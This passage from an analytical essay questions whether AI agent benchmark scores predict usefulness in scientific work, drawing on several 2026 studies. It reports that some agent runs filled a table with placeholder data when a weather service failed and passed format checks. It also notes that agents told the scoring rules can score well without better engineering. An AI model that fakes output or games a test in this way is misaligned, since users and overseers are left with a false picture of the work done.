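The structured request raised the average score from 27 to 75 out of 100 and the success rate from 5% to 76% across 125 matched pairs of runs on seven tasks. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is how people specify the work, rather than what agents can do.

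The low score on the original requests partly reflects the scoring. A language model that examined the 120 failures on these requests attributed 101 of them to unclear requirements. In most of these, the agent had done reasonable engineering but delivered it in the wrong form, for example in one file instead of seven daily ones. In a task about collecting weather data, nine runs retrieved the right data but failed because the table had no columns for coordinates, which the request hadn't mentioned. A colleague would have used the table or asked for the missing columns. Telling an agent the scoring rules also helps it score well without making it a better engineer, and 30% of the follow-up questions were about those rules.

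A score from a well-specified benchmark predicts results for people who write well-specified requests. In Buildrix, writing such a request took engineers a median of 65 minutes, even though most of them said they build agents. That is far less than the 8 to 160 hours they reported for doing the projects themselves, but a user who skips this step can't expect the benchmark's results.

With structured requests, agents averaged 78 points and the engineers 84. The comparison is skewed in both directions. The engineers have a 100% success rate because Jiang and colleagues accepted a task only if the engineer's own result passed. But the engineers' average includes scores of 27 and 56 on two tasks where their results were close to the pass marks. They must have averaged about 98 on the other six, so the small gap between agents and engineers depends heavily on those two tasks.

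Agents did slightly worse with expert advice. Their success rate fell from 79% to 68%, and their scores fell in 59 matched pairs and rose in 40. In a task about a heat pump, the agent followed the engineer's method step by step in 15 of 18 runs with advice and scored 94.4, the same as the engineer. In eleven runs, the agent looked more closely at the errors, found that the pump behaves differently in cold weather, and scored at least 99.5.

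The order of the models was also unexpected. Claude Haiku 5.5 succeeded in 88% of its runs, and the much more expensive Claude Opus 5.5 in 78%. The gap may be chance, since it amounts to two or three runs out of about 24 for each model. But a user who paid more for Opus because of its general reputation would have gained nothing on these eight tasks.

When the weather service was unreachable, nine runs filled the table with placeholder values. The files looked right but contained no real work, and they passed the format checks and earned 50 points. A user who judged the files by their appearance would have overestimated the agent more than the benchmark did.

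### Problems from outside scientists

*A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) has the design closest to a forecast. Yang's system turns a scientist's description into a simulation. Before the run, its Judge Agent checks whether the problem has a stable solution and whether the chosen method should converge on it. After the run, the Judge Agent estimates a bound on the error.

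Yang first developed the checks on 12 standard problems. Twelve scientists from as many institutions then each submitted six problems that they had already solved in their own research. A coordinator from outside the company collected all 72 before the system ran any of them. The results were as follows:

| | 12 development problems | 72 outside problems |
|---|---|---|
| With the Judge Agent | 100% | 89% |
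| Without it | 58% | 53% |

The version with the Judge Agent still did better than the version without it on new problems, and success rates fell only moderately. The Judge Agent helped even more on the 24 hardest outside problems, where it raised the success rate from 29% to 79%. This is encouraging evidence that automatic mathematical checks help on problems their developer didn't choose.

Yang's study is weak evidence about benchmarks in general. It covers only two versions of one system, which is too few to establish a correlation. The scientists also picked problems they had already solved, which leaves out those where nobody knows what a right answer looks like. Yang is the only author and works for NextGen PlatformAI, the company behind the system. Yang says the team set the success criteria before running the tasks, but an independent group should repeat the study before a laboratory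 relies on the 89% figure.

Some of the comparisons with experts make the system look closer to the experts than it was. Yang reports that it reached 99% of expert quality in reconstructing medical scans. That figure is the ratio of two image-quality scores, 31.7 decibels for the system and 32.1 for the expert-tuned software. Decibels are logarithmic, so a gap of 0.4 means that the system's typical squared error was about 10% larger. In a seismic imaging problem, the reported 95% of expert quality corresponds to a squared error about 41% larger. Whether an error that much larger matters depends on what the image is for.

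### Evidence from actual use

Field studies of scientific analysis are scarce, and the closest randomised trial is about laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues studied 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

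The trial suggests that a model's knowledge doesn't necessarily improve results at the bench. A novice can receive correct advice and still ruin a sample. But the participants did the work by hand and no agent analysed their data, so an agent that only has to write and run code might do much better. The trial found no significant difference, but that doesn't rule out a modest benefit, and the models are now more than a year old. To test whether scores predict usefulness, a trial would also have to compare several models with different scores.

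Companies that build agents have evidence from tasks closer to their own research, though they also have a reason to present it favourably. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. Agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models. If success varies this much between jobs in one field, a laboratory can't use a single average to predict much about a particular job.

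*ARE-bench* (2026) bases its tasks on researchers' own working sessions and folders, which should capture some of the disorder that other benchmarks remove. But it is still a benchmark, and a researcher using an agent in real work can change the question halfway through or decide that the whole approach was a mistake.

Software development is a helpful analogy because projects already have a maintainer who decides what goes into the shared code. An agent's code may pass every automatic test and still be code the maintainer would reject. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tries to build the maintainer's standard into its scoring. It gives partial credit for what works, limits the score if something essential is missing, and gives zero to changes that nobody should accept. Its graders are only stand-ins for a maintainer, and its creators plan to check how often an independent judge disagrees with the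 graders.

Scientists make similar decisions whenever they keep, correct or discard an agent's analysis, but they seldom record them. A group of laboratories could do so with little effort, noting the model, the harness and the reason for each correction. If they recorded the agents' benchmark scores beforehand and then assigned comparable requests to different agents at random, they would have most of the data needed to test whether the scores predict performance. They would also have to reanalyse some of the accepted results independently, since a scientist may keep a wrong analysis because it looks convincing.
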